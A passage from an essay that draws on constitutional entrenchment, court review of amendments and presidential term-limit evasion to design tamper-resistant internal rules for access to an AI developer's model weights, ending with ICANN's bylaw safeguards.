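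The people who apply that standard also need protection from dismissal. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its constitution committee backed a stricter rule for dismissing a parliamentary ombudsman, an official who supervises public authorities on parliament's behalf. Dismissal for loss of confidence would require three quarters of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all members. The example policy should likewise use the upper tier for dismissing panel members and the person who reads the logs, so that three votes are not enough to remove the people who would object.

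## Unamendable clauses and courts that strike down amendments

People with enough votes in enough bodies, and enough time, can get past every device described so far. Some constitutions go further and bar any majority from changing certain principles. Courts in several countries have also struck down amendments that had won all the required votes, sometimes when no clause required it. For rule B, a developer might want both a core of the access policy that no vote can remove and a reviewer to defend it.

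### Germany's Article 79(3)

The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change anything else, and Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Inviolable* notes that they have often done so.

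The drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind. Its 1919 constitution put no limit on what a two-thirds majority could change, and lawmakers got used to using that majority to pass statutes that contradicted the constitution without changing its text. In March 1933 parliament used this procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, but the vote was hardly free, since the police had arrested the communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. Still, the Act looked lawful, which made it easier for officials and judges to go along with it.

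An unamendable clause would probably not have stopped Hitler, but it would have given a legal reason to any official who wanted to refuse. The Basic Law also dealt with Weimar's other weakness by requiring, in Article 79(1), that an amendment expressly change the text. This rules out the kind of amendment by implication that New Mexico's attorney general accepted.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can enforce Article 79(3) but has never struck down an amendment under it. It came closest in 1970, when it reviewed an amendment that let the security services tap telephones without telling the people concerned and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. Five judges voted to uphold the amendment and three dissented. The majority reasoned that parliament may modify a protected principle for good reasons in a special situation.

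Article 79(3) does not mention itself, so it seems open to the same two-step change as the US clause on equal votes in the Senate. Roznai (2017), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, rejects this two-step change for unamendable clauses in general, along with the bolder view that a single amendment could remove both the clause and what it protects. He holds that such clauses protect themselves by implication, because otherwise people could do indirectly what they may not do directly. Most German constitutional lawyers also think that Article 79(3) implicitly protects itself.

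The implied protection failed in Portugal. The country's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production an unamendable principle. In 1989 parliament amended the unamendable clause itself to remove that principle. Nobody asked the court to review the change, so it stood.

The Basic Law can also be replaced. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In 2009 the Constitutional Court left open whether that constitution would have to respect the principles protected by Article 79(3).

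### Why an amendment might be invalid

Unamendable clauses like Germany's have become common. Roznai found them in 17% of constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. He developed a theory to explain why these clauses are binding and why some unwritten limits on amendment also apply.

The theory starts from the distinction Emmanuel Sieyès drew during the French Revolution between constituent and constituted powers. Constituent power is the people's power to create a constitution, and no earlier law limits it. The constitution creates constituted powers, such as parliaments and courts, so they must keep within it. The power to amend seems to belong in both categories, because it produces constitutional law but only with the constitution's permission. Roznai calls it a secondary constituent power and the people's own power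 the primary one.

He then argues as follows:

1. The people delegate the secondary power to some body, such as a two-thirds majority in parliament.
2. A delegate is a kind of trustee, who holds the power for a purpose and on the terms that came with it.
3. The amending body must therefore obey any written limit. If an amendment conflicts with an unamendable clause, the clause prevails because it comes from a higher source, just as a constitution prevails over a later statute.
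4. The purpose of the power is to amend the constitution. The amending body may not use it to destroy the constitution or the basic principles that give it its identity, even if no clause forbids this.

When two rules have the same rank, the later one prevails. The third step explains that this principle does not apply here because, Roznai argues, an amendment does not have the same rank as what the people themselves enacted.

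An amending body cannot make its own amendments unamendable, because its later decisions have the same rank as its earlier ones. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery. Roznai thinks a later amendment could have repealed it. If he is right, the access committee cannot remove its own power to change rule B, and the body that created the committee has to do it.

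### Objections to the theory

Carlos Bernal-Pulido calls the fourth step a non sequitur, an objection Roznai answers in their *Article Review/Response* (2013). An amending body could follow every procedural rule and still replace the whole constitution, and the idea of a derived power doesn't rule this out. The theory resolves the apparent paradox by showing that an amending power can have unwritten limits, but it doesn't show that every amending power must have them or that judges are justified in enforcing them.

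Roznai replies that delegated power is inherently limited. Even the broadest delegation is made for some purpose, and a power to amend a constitution does not include the power to replace it. This argument works well enough where a constitution provides only for amendment. But a principal can delegate as much power as it likes. A trust deed may allow the trustees to wind up the trust, and Spain's constitution provides a more difficult procedure for changing the entire text. So whether there are unwritten limits seems to depend on the terms of the delegation, and someone who wants limits should write them into it.

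There is also some doubt about who the principal is. Acar argues in *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (2017) that the people change with every generation, so it is hard to attribute the founders' unwritten intentions to them. Roznai says the people can always use their primary power to make a new constitution. Acar answers that there is no mechanism for calling on a power that is, by definition, outside the law.

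Chile is an awkward case for the theory because its people never freely made the constitution. The military government imposed it in 1980 after a plebiscite without electoral registers. According to *The inconsistencies of the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Pardo-Álvarez, 2025), Chileans have since amended it more than seventy times, removing most of what one leading scholar regarded as its identity, including unusually high voting thresholds. A court that protected that identity could have struck down many of the amendments that helped return the country to democracy.

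The main democratic objection to the doctrine is that it gives judges the final say. If judges can strike down amendments, people who dislike a ruling can't rely on amending the constitution to override it, which is the remedy that defenders of ordinary judicial review often cite. As Pardo-Álvarez puts it, the judges then control the conditions of their own legitimacy.

Roznai replies that democracy requires more than majority decisions. A vote by 90% of the population to kill the other 10% would not be democratic, so protecting the conditions of democracy can be democratic. He also argues that when a court enforces a written limit, the constitution's authors are responsible for the restriction. And he adds that the court does not really have the last word, because it blocks only the amending body and leaves the people free to change even basic principles themselves, for example through a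 referendum or a special convention. In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai claims only that this mitigates many of the objections, and he wants countries to use unamendability with great care.

The last reply is the most important, but its strength depends on whether the constitution provides for a convention that people can actually summon. If it does, the judges have only sent the question to a different body; otherwise they have decided it themselves. Someone must also distinguish a real decision of the people from one that a government has manufactured, and in practice that will probably be the same judges.

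These difficulties are smaller inside a company. The board of directors created the access committee, everyone knows who the directors are, and they can meet at short notice. A reviewer who cancels a committee decision therefore returns it to the board as the principal. But if the chief executive dominates the board, the board may want to remove the core, in which case the theory of delegation does not protect it.

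### Four rulings

*Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Tommasini, 2024) gives an early estimate that about two thirds of the national courts with power to review amendments gave themselves that power. India's Supreme Court did so in 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*. The head of a Hindu monastery had challenged land reforms, and the case expanded to include the validity of several constitutional amendments. One declared that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including fundamental rights. Another protected certain laws on the distribution of property from challenge under some of those rights, and barred courts from reviewing whether such a law served its declared purpose.

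By seven votes to six, the Court held that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. Justice Khanna, whose vote decided the case, quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad's argument that an amending body cannot change the pillars that support its own authority. The Court then upheld everything the government wanted except the part that prevented courts from checking a law's declared purpose.

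The government retaliated anyway. Within two days it passed over three senior judges from the majority to make one of the dissenters chief justice. The Court still used the doctrine in 1975 to strike down an amendment that put Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's disputed election beyond judicial review, but it also upheld her election, so she kept her office. Parliament later tried to abolish the review of amendments altogether, and the Court struck that down too.

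Tommasini argues that courts have established this power partly through strategy, by acting when political competition makes retaliation risky, choosing low-stakes cases, or announcing the power while letting the government win. In both Indian rulings, the court did the last of these. A company's reviewer would be similarly tempted to establish its authority on small matters and give way on the one change the chief executive badly wants.

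In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down, by four votes to one, a constitutional amendment that changed how judges are appointed. India's senior judges had long chosen new judges themselves, through a group called the collegium. In 2014 Parliament replaced it with a commission of six: three judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Any two members could block a candidate. The amendment passed the lower house by 367 votes to none and the upper house by 179 to none, and more than half of the states ratified it. The Court's majority reasoned that judicial independence belongs to the basic structure and requires judges to have the decisive voice in appointments, which the commission's non-judges could have taken away.

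The collegium resumed selecting judges, and the Court and the government argued for years about its procedures. The worry about political influence was reasonable, since the government is the most frequent litigant in the Indian courts. But the judges were ruling on their own power to choose their colleagues, and they overruled a nearly unanimous Parliament. A developer should not let a reviewer alone decide on changes to how that reviewer is appointed.

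Colombia's constitution lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural errors. The Court reasoned that procedure includes whether the body making the change had the competence to make it, and that a power to amend the constitution does not include a power to replace it. To test for replacement, the Court identifies an essential element of the constitution, shows that the element runs through the text as a whole, and asks whether the change would substitute something fundamentally different for it.

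Colombia's 1991 constitution originally barred presidents from re-election. A 2004 amendment allowed a second term, and the Constitutional Court accepted it. Supporters of President Álvaro Uribe then collected about four million signatures for a referendum on allowing a third. In February 2010 the Court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two. It found serious procedural faults, including campaign spending over the legal limit and a question that Congress reworded after people had signed. It also found that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it. The officials meant to check the president had staggered terms, and a president who stayed for twelve years could influence the choice of most of them. Rule D gives a long-serving chief executive the same advantage over the committee.

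Uribe accepted the ruling. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election that year, and Congress restored the ban on re-election in 2015. Of the four rulings, this one did the most to stop an incumbent from extending their power, but its effect depended on Uribe's compliance. The procedural faults probably helped, because people could accept the result without accepting the replacement doctrine.

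Israel has no single written constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, passes Basic Laws, most of which it can amend by a simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended a Basic Law by 64 votes to none, with the opposition boycotting. The amendment stopped courts from overturning decisions of the government or its ministers for being extremely unreasonable. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had relied largely on that standard to disqualify a minister with criminal convictions.

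All fifteen judges heard the challenge. On 1 January 2024, twelve held that the Court can review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and the Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. The test was whether the amendment severely harmed the core characteristics of Israel as a Jewish and democratic state. Two judges in the majority had retired in October and could sign judgments for only three months after retiring, so a ruling later in January would probably have gone the other way. The government, by then at war in Gaza, criticised the ruling but did not defy it. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the composition of the committee that will select future judges.

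In two of these cases, one vote decided the outcome. A chief executive who can fill a single seat on a reviewing body may therefore be able to reverse its position on the most important question it hears.

### Listed limits and vague ones

Article 79(3) lists what it protects, but under the basic structure and replacement doctrines, judges decide what is essential, usually after someone has tried to change it. In January 2019, for example, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment on security clearances for judges because it violated an "implicit substantive core" that is not written in the constitution (Garlicki and Roznai, 2019).

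Dixon and Landau's comparison of precise rules and broad standards suggests that a vague limit is harder to evade through careful drafting. In 1950 the drafters of India's constitution could hardly have foreseen an amendment to protect one prime minister's election, so they would not have included it in a list of forbidden amendments. But Garlicki and Roznai doubt that courts can use the doctrine effectively against a series of small changes, because each one may look too minor to strike down.

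The same vagueness makes the power easier to abuse. During the pandemic, Chile's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment that let people withdraw 10% of their pension savings. It seems to have treated the president's exclusive right to propose pension laws as part of the country's constitutional identity, although Pardo-Álvarez finds the reasoning ambiguous and inadequate. A Honduran court used similar reasoning against a term limit that was part of the original constitution rather than an amendment. An explicit list of unamendable clauses lets politicians know in advance what they may not change.

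Judges may all accept a vague limit but disagree about its content. The majority in *Kesavananda* did not agree on a list of basic features. Acar points out that the status of even the right to property, the original cause of the conflict, was uncertain. Parliament removed it from the fundamental rights in 1978, so it was apparently not a basic feature. Some texts may have no core principles for judges to identify. *Assessing constitutional amendment* notes that Mexico's Supreme Court has no theory of implicit limits, and that a century of piecemeal revision has left the constitution so incoherent that the court would struggle to construct one. An access policy that staff have patched every few weeks would be similarly incoherent.

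Even when a constitution lists its protected principles, courts must use judgement to apply the broad ones. Turkey's constitution expressly bars amendments to secularism. In 2008 its Constitutional Court used this bar to strike down an amendment intended to let women wear headscarves at universities, although the Court's formal power covered only procedure. Two years later another amendment changed the Court's composition. Garlicki and Roznai report that the Court has since become much more restrained, which the legal scholar Ergun Özbudun attributes to the governing party's control of the judiciary. Neither listed nor unlisted limits work once the reviewer has been captured, but outsiders can more easily notice when a reviewer fails to enforce listed ones.

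A reviewer also needs a test for how much change is too much. According to Duncan's (2018) review of Roznai's book in the *New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law*, Roznai would have courts uphold an amendment that only makes an exception to a basic principle. For example, a ban on burning the flag limits free expression without destroying it. The German judges who upheld secret telephone tapping reasoned similarly. This test is far too lenient for rule B, because the company could lose the weights through even a brief exception.

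### What a reviewer of access rules would need

An equivalent for access policy needs five things: a stated core of protected rules, a reviewer outside the chain of command, someone entitled to complain, a way for that person to learn of the change, and a remedy that restores the old rule. A company can supply the first by writing it down, but it lacks the other four by default.

The core should be short and concrete. The three questions from the previous section, on logging, approval and plural access, would be enough. The board should adopt this core, since the committee cannot bind itself. The text should state that the clause protecting the core is also protected, and that a temporary exception counts as a change.

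Nobody in an ordinary company is placed to act as a constitutional court. Lawyers and security staff report, through their managers, to the chief executive. The board is above the chief executive, but it meets only a few times a year, often includes the chief executive, and may have approved the disputed change. The separate panel proposed earlier is also unsuitable, because it votes on changes to the upper tier and would be judging its own decision. The reviewer should be a third body, perhaps three outsiders with the same safeguards on appointment, removal and pay as the panel, but with no vote on the rules they review. To limit abuse, they should give written reasons and be able to cancel a change but not write a replacement.

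An employee who thinks the committee has broken the access policy can ordinarily complain only to a manager. Courts will not usually hear the complaint, because the policy is an internal document that gives the employee no rights. The developer would have to give panel members, all staff with model access and the outside evaluators a right to complain, and protect them from retaliation. Even then, everyone might stay silent, as they did in Portugal. Colombia avoids this risk for constitutional referendums, which the Constitutional Court must review before the vote whether or not anyone complains. A developer could require the same advance review for every change that affects the core.

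People can complain only about changes they know of. States publish amendments, but a company can change its internal rules without telling anyone, and a software setting even more easily. Duncan observes that leaders can undermine a constitution without amending its text. An administrator can likewise undermine the access rules by switching off the second approval. The reviewer therefore needs automatic notice of changes to both the text and the settings, from a system that the administrators making those changes cannot pause. Staff also need to see the changes, except for details that would help an attacker.

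The remedy is the hardest part. When India's Supreme Court struck down the appointments commission, the collegium could resume its work. But cancelling a change to rule B would not bring back weights that somebody had copied in the meantime. The old setting should therefore stay in force until the reviewer has approved a change to the core. If an unauthorised change takes effect anyway, the reviewer should be able to order the system back to its previous state and cancel every permission and key issued under the invalid rule.

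Courts depend on other officials to carry out such orders. In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". But a company's reviewer with a cryptographic key like those proposed for the committee members could block a change to the core without anyone's cooperation, as long as nobody tampers with the software.

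## How office-holders get round entrenched rules

Leaders can often escape a constitutional limit without breaking the law. In 2013 the legal scholar David Landau coined the term "abusive constitutionalism" for using constitutional amendment or replacement to make a country significantly less democratic. This is harder to oppose than a coup, because the leader can point to a vote that followed the prescribed procedure.

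Landau and Rosalind Dixon argued in a 2015 article that courts should be able to strike down such amendments, but only within narrow limits. They compare a court's ruling to a speed bump, which they expect to delay a popular leader and make the change harder, not to prevent it permanently. In the meantime, the leader may lose support or an election. Because judges can abuse this power too, Dixon and Landau would limit it to changes that seriously threaten the democratic minimum core, and would have judges compare their view of what is essential with the practice of other democracies. Chile's court would probably have failed that test when it protected the president's control over pension bills. Hungary's changes might have passed the test one by one, so judges also need to consider their combined effect.

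### Sixty attempts to outstay a term limit

Presidential term limits are a good test of entrenchment, because the rule is usually precise and the person it restrains has the motive and the means to remove it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 cases from 106 countries in which a president's final term was due to expire between 2000 and 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay on. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution, and in 46 of the 60 attempts the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

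| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Amending the constitution gives a president the firmest legal footing, but it failed fairly often. All 16 attempts to abolish the limit succeeded, but only 9 of the 24 more modest amendments did, probably because only very powerful presidents try to abolish a limit. The success rates of the other routes may also depend on who chose them, and they are based on very few cases.

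A demanding amendment procedure can even help a powerful president. Rwanda's constitution required a three-quarters vote in both houses of parliament and a referendum to change the presidential term limit. Supporters of President Paul Kagame gathered 3.6 million signatures, parliament approved the change overwhelmingly, and 98.9% of voters backed it. Kagame could then present his decision to run again as a concession to popular demand.

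Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, President Chiluba abandoned an amendment the day before it was due to be introduced because he realised it might be defeated. Versteeg and colleagues point out that an amendment is a visible event that opponents can organise against.

Courts did much less to stop these attempts. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded, when it blocked President Uribe's third term. Niger's court ruled against President Tandja, who then dissolved it. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president. These figures may understate the value of courts, since a president who expects to lose in court may never try. Still, an obstacle that merely delays a president helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

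Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return to office later, and that a permanent ban gives them more reason to attack the constitution. If an access policy bars people from reintroducing defeated proposals, this is a reason to keep the bar temporary.

### Hungary won the threshold first

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and slightly more than two thirds of the seats. BTI (2026), an international index of democracy and governance, attributes the victory to widespread dissatisfaction with the previous government after a political scandal and the financial crisis. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, so two thirds of its members could amend the constitution without anyone else's approval.

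The last obstacle was a clause added in 1995 that required four fifths of parliament's members to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012), by Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele, recounts how Fidesz deleted the clause by an ordinary two-thirds vote, since the four-fifths requirement did not cover the clause's own repeal. Commentators have long debated the same two-step change, repealing the protection and then changing what it protected, in connection with the US Senate.

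Fidesz then turned to the Constitutional Court. Nominating a judge had required support from several parties, but new rules let the governing majority choose alone. After the Court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away most of the Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. It also enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen. Parliament adopted the new constitution in April 2011, while most of the opposition stayed away.

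The Court still resisted occasionally. In December 2012 it annulled a number of rules that Fidesz had placed in a separate set of "transitional provisions". Parliament responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote several of those rules into the constitution itself. The amendment also allowed the Court to review constitutional amendments only on procedure.

### Mexico and Pakistan changed the reviewer

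In Mexico's 2024 election, the governing party, Morena, and its allies won 73% of the seats in the lower house with about 54% of the vote. They fell three seats short of two thirds in the Senate and recruited opposition senators to make up the difference. In September they amended the constitution so that voters would elect all federal judges, including those of the Supreme Court. A second amendment, in October, barred court challenges to constitutional amendments, including challenges already pending.

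Despite the new bar, seven of the Supreme Court's eleven justices were prepared to strike down parts of the judicial reform on 5 November, but an older rule required eight votes to invalidate a law. Voters chose a new Supreme Court the following June, with a turnout of about 13%.

Pakistan's constitution has barred courts from questioning amendments since 1985. In 2015, most of the Supreme Court's judges held that the court could review amendments anyway, on grounds similar to India's basic structure doctrine. A written ban does little if judges decline to apply it. Pakistan's governing coalition later changed which judges would hear constitutional cases.

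Pakistan's governing coalition changed which judges hear constitutional cases in two stages. The 26th Amendment, in October 2024, assigned these cases to special benches and gave politicians more influence over judicial appointments. In June 2025 one of these benches overturned a ruling that had awarded the main opposition party a share of the seats reserved for women and minorities. The coalition received many of those seats, which gave it a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly. It used that majority in November 2025 to pass the 27th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases, including any challenge to the amendment itself, from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

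### Honduras left the text alone

Honduras had one of the strictest term limits in the world. Its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, prohibited amending this ban, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on whether to call a constituent assembly. His opponents accused him of seeking re-election, and soldiers flew him to Costa Rica.

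President Juan Orlando Hernández got past the same ban without amending it. In December 2012, when he led Congress, it dismissed and replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015 the chamber declared the ban inapplicable, ruling that it violated political rights and freedom of expression. Lawmakers from Hernández's party had brought one of the two cases and a former president the other. Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. In 2021, when that term was nearly over, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that indefinite re-election is not a human right.

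An unamendable clause puts great pressure on the judges who review it. No majority in Congress could lawfully have lifted the ban, so controlling five judges became more valuable than controlling two thirds of the legislature. Because the change came through a court ruling, opponents also had no long ratification campaign in which to organise.

### The order of attack

Office-holders in these countries generally had to win enough votes, then take control of the reviewer or limit its powers. They could then change the protected rule, or leave its text alone and have a friendly court reinterpret it. Hungary followed this order closely. In Pakistan, influence over the reviewer came before the two-thirds majority and helped produce it. Hernández needed only enough votes to replace the judges, not enough to amend the ban.

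Taking control of the reviewing court is the easiest step to overlook. Changes to the number of judges, their retirement age and the types of case they may hear seem administrative, and a government can often find a decent reason for them. A proposal to let the president stay for life draws protesters, but by then the court that might have stopped it may have new members.

### When entrenchment protects those who did the capturing

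Fidesz also made its own arrangements hard to undo. It greatly expanded the range of "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or change only with a two-thirds majority. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, notes that many of Orbán's appointees had terms of six, nine or twelve years, while parliament's term is four. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, became president of the Constitutional Court in 2025 and was due to stay until 2037.

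The constitution also let Fidesz appointees obstruct a future government. Parliament could not pass a budget without the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council, and the president could dissolve parliament if it missed the 31 March deadline. Fidesz had appointed all three council members, for terms ending between 2029 and 2034. Any two of them could therefore block the budget and allow a president from their own side to call an early election.

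In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). According to Sadurski's *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026), Tisza won about 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote. The same share of the vote had given Fidesz 67.8% of the seats in 2022. The electoral system's large bonus for the winner helped Fidesz entrench its rules and later helped Tisza remove them.

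Scheppele had expected President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to stall the most important reforms, but they did not. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that parliament passed the 17th Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally absent. Sulyok signed it and left office, saying he had no choice, according to the Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The Court had little legal basis for intervening because Fidesz had banned it from reviewing the substance of amendments.

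OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) describes what else the amendment did:

- It shortened constitutional judges' terms from twelve years to nine and restored a retirement age of 70. Four of the fifteen judges, including Polt, lost their seats.
- It returned public finance, state assets and some other subjects to ordinary laws.
- It abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget.
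- It restored the Court's full power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

In August parliament elected András Baka to replace Sulyok. Baka had been president of the Supreme Court until Orbán's judicial reforms cut his term short in 2011 (Xinhua, *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president*, 2026).

The new government overcame sixteen years of entrenchment within about three months of taking office, but only because Tisza had eight more seats than it needed to change the constitution. With 132 seats, it would still have had a large majority but would have needed opposition votes to change the constitution or any cardinal law. In Poland, a coalition opposed to the previous governing party won narrowly in 2023, but the president and the Constitutional Tribunal remained on that party's side. Scheppele finds that the coalition has had only modest success in restoring the courts.

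People with no sympathy for Fidesz also criticized the speed of Hungary's reversal. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Hungary*, objects that the government allowed five days for public comment and amended the constitution instead of using the existing impeachment procedure, which the Constitutional Court would have conducted. It compares the new retirement age to one that Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges, which the EU's top court found unlawful. Critics cited by OSW fear that later majorities will copy the method. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals perilous but necessary. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, will discuss them on 11 and 12 December.

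Following every inherited rule would have left the people who captured the institutions in charge of repairing them. But a government that dismisses a president by amendment makes it easier for the next one to do the same, perhaps with worse motives. Tisza says it wants a more proportional electoral system, so that a single party is less likely to win a two-thirds majority (HNonline, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). That would reduce the danger, but it would also make Tisza's own changes harder to reverse.

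Entrenchment can shield individuals too. Pakistan's 27th Amendment gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution. A later government would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to withdraw it.

A developer could face Hungary's problem after a change of leadership. Suppose a chief executive gets allies onto the panel and the reviewer, moves the rules on dismissal into the upper tier, and then leaves. The new board cannot easily remove these allies, because every safeguard meant for independent members protects them. The developer should therefore check that members are independent before it entrenches their positions. It should also stagger their terms, so one board cannot fill most of the seats at once. For members who were never independent, the policy could allow early removal if the board and an outside arbitrator both agree and publish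 their reasons to the staff.

### The same routes through the example policy

By now the example policy has a committee, a panel and a separate reviewer made up of three outsiders. A chief executive who wants to get round rule B, the two-person check, could adapt each of the routes that worked in states:

| Route in a state | Counterpart in the example policy | A rule that would obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
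| Replace or outnumber the judges | Dismiss reviewers early, or add seats | Changes to seats and terms use the upper tier and take effect only for future terms |
| Limit what the court may review | Exclude "operational settings" from the reviewer's remit | Narrowing the remit counts as weakening the core |
| Reinterpret the protected rule | Decide that an automated check is one of the "two people" in rule B | A new interpretation goes through the same procedure as a new rule |
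| Write a new constitution | Move the model to a subsidiary with its own policy | The policy follows the weights wherever they go |

Adding seats to the reviewer is more effective than it looks. If each member again has an independent 0.3 chance of approving a harmful change, at least two of the three members approve it 21.6% of the time. If the chief executive expands the reviewer to five and picks two new members who will vote for the change, approval takes three votes, but only one of the original three has to agree. The change then passes 65.7% of the time. Delaying the new seats until the next regular appointments, and having someone else make those appointments, would remove most of this advantage.

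A chief executive could also leave the membership alone and require the reviewers to be unanimous before they cancel a change. This would make cancellation much less likely, even though it sounds like a reasonable precaution against overreach. If each of three reviewers independently objects with probability 0.7, a majority objects 78.4% of the time, but all three object only 34.3% of the time. A voting rule saved Mexico's judicial reform in the same way, so the developer should protect the reviewers' voting rule as strongly as their membership.

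Redefinition is harder to prevent because every rule needs interpreting. Rule A requires the system to log all use of "the strongest internal model". A research team could call a newer and stronger model an unfinished experiment and use it without logging. Rule B covers "the model's weights", and someone may argue that this excludes a compressed copy or a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The policy should define these terms by what the model can do, and specify that copies and close derivatives count. Some doubtful cases will remain, so staff should have to treat them as covered until the reviewer decides.

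If a new policy counts as changing every protected rule it omits, a company can't easily escape those rules by replacing its policy. It could still escape them by moving the model elsewhere, leaving the old policy in force at a company that no longer has the weights. Transferring the weights to a subsidiary, a partner or a buyer should therefore require the upper-tier procedure, and the recipient should have to adopt the core before it receives them. An internal policy doesn't bind another company, so the developer would need to put this in a contract that somebody other than the chief executive can enforce.

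The term-limit data suggest that resistance from people outside the formal procedure can matter more than the reviewer. In a company, these are mostly staff, who can refuse to carry out a change, complain to the board or threaten to leave. They can organise against a proposal to abolish rule B if they hear of it in time, but a redefinition in an internal memo gives them much less to react to. The reviewer should therefore send all staff with model access a plain explanation of each new interpretation before it takes effect.

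## Private bodies that made their own rules hard to change

A developer that entrenches its access policy has no army or constitutional court to enforce it. Other private organisations also lack these, but some have still made parts of their own rules hard to change. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, gives outside groups a veto over changes to its most important bylaws. Debian, a volunteer software project, requires its members to agree by three to one before its protected rules can change. At Anthropic, itself a frontier AI developer, a trust elects most of the board, and changing the trust requires a special procedure.

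### ICANN: a veto for outside groups

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that decides, among other things, which domain endings (such as .org) exist and who runs them. Until 2016 it did part of this work under a contract with the US government, which agreed to let the contract lapse only after ICANN had accepted new limits on its board. Few boards volunteer for such limits, but ICANN's had a strong reason to accept them because only the government could make ICANN independent.

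Most of ICANN's bylaws are "Standard", but ICANN (2025) lists several areas as "Fundamental", including its mission, how it selects directors, its accountability mechanisms, its duty to maintain the internet's central registries, and the requirements for amending the bylaws. Making the amendment requirements themselves Fundamental amounts to double entrenchment.

| | Standard bylaws | Fundamental Bylaws |
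|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Two thirds of all directors | Three quarters of all directors |
| If the outside groups do nothing | The change takes effect | The change fails |
| What the outside groups need in order to act | Three groups for rejection, and at most one against it | Three groups for approval, and at most one against it |

With no vacancies, ICANN has 16 voting directors, so the board needs 11 votes for a standard change and 12 for a fundamental one. One more vote adds little protection. The main protection is that a fundamental change also needs approval from the Empowered Community, a body made up of ICANN's stakeholder groups, whereas a standard change takes effect unless that body rejects it.

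Five outside groups share this veto. They represent the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country endings such as .uk, the businesses and other organisations involved in general endings such as .com, governments, and ordinary internet users. ICANN's *Notice of Board Approval of Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (2024) went to all five, since each decides for itself. Together they form the Empowered Community, which is a legal person under California law and so can take ICANN to court. Two objections block a fundamental change, so if all five groups take a side, the board needs four approvals.

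The community can also remove individual directors or, if four groups agree, the whole board. It can reject budgets and plans too. In 2026 the Number Resource Organization, which acts for the address registries, notified its members of one standard bylaw change, two budgets and a five-year plan, any of which they could petition to reject. But only the board can start the amendment procedure, so the community cannot change a fundamental rule that the board wants to keep.

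ICANN's equivalent of a constitutional court is its independent review process. Anyone materially harmed by an ICANN decision can bring a case, as can the Empowered Community. A panel, usually of three people, decides whether the board or staff broke the bylaws. The panellists may not replace the board's reasonable judgement with their own, but their rulings bind ICANN and courts can enforce them.

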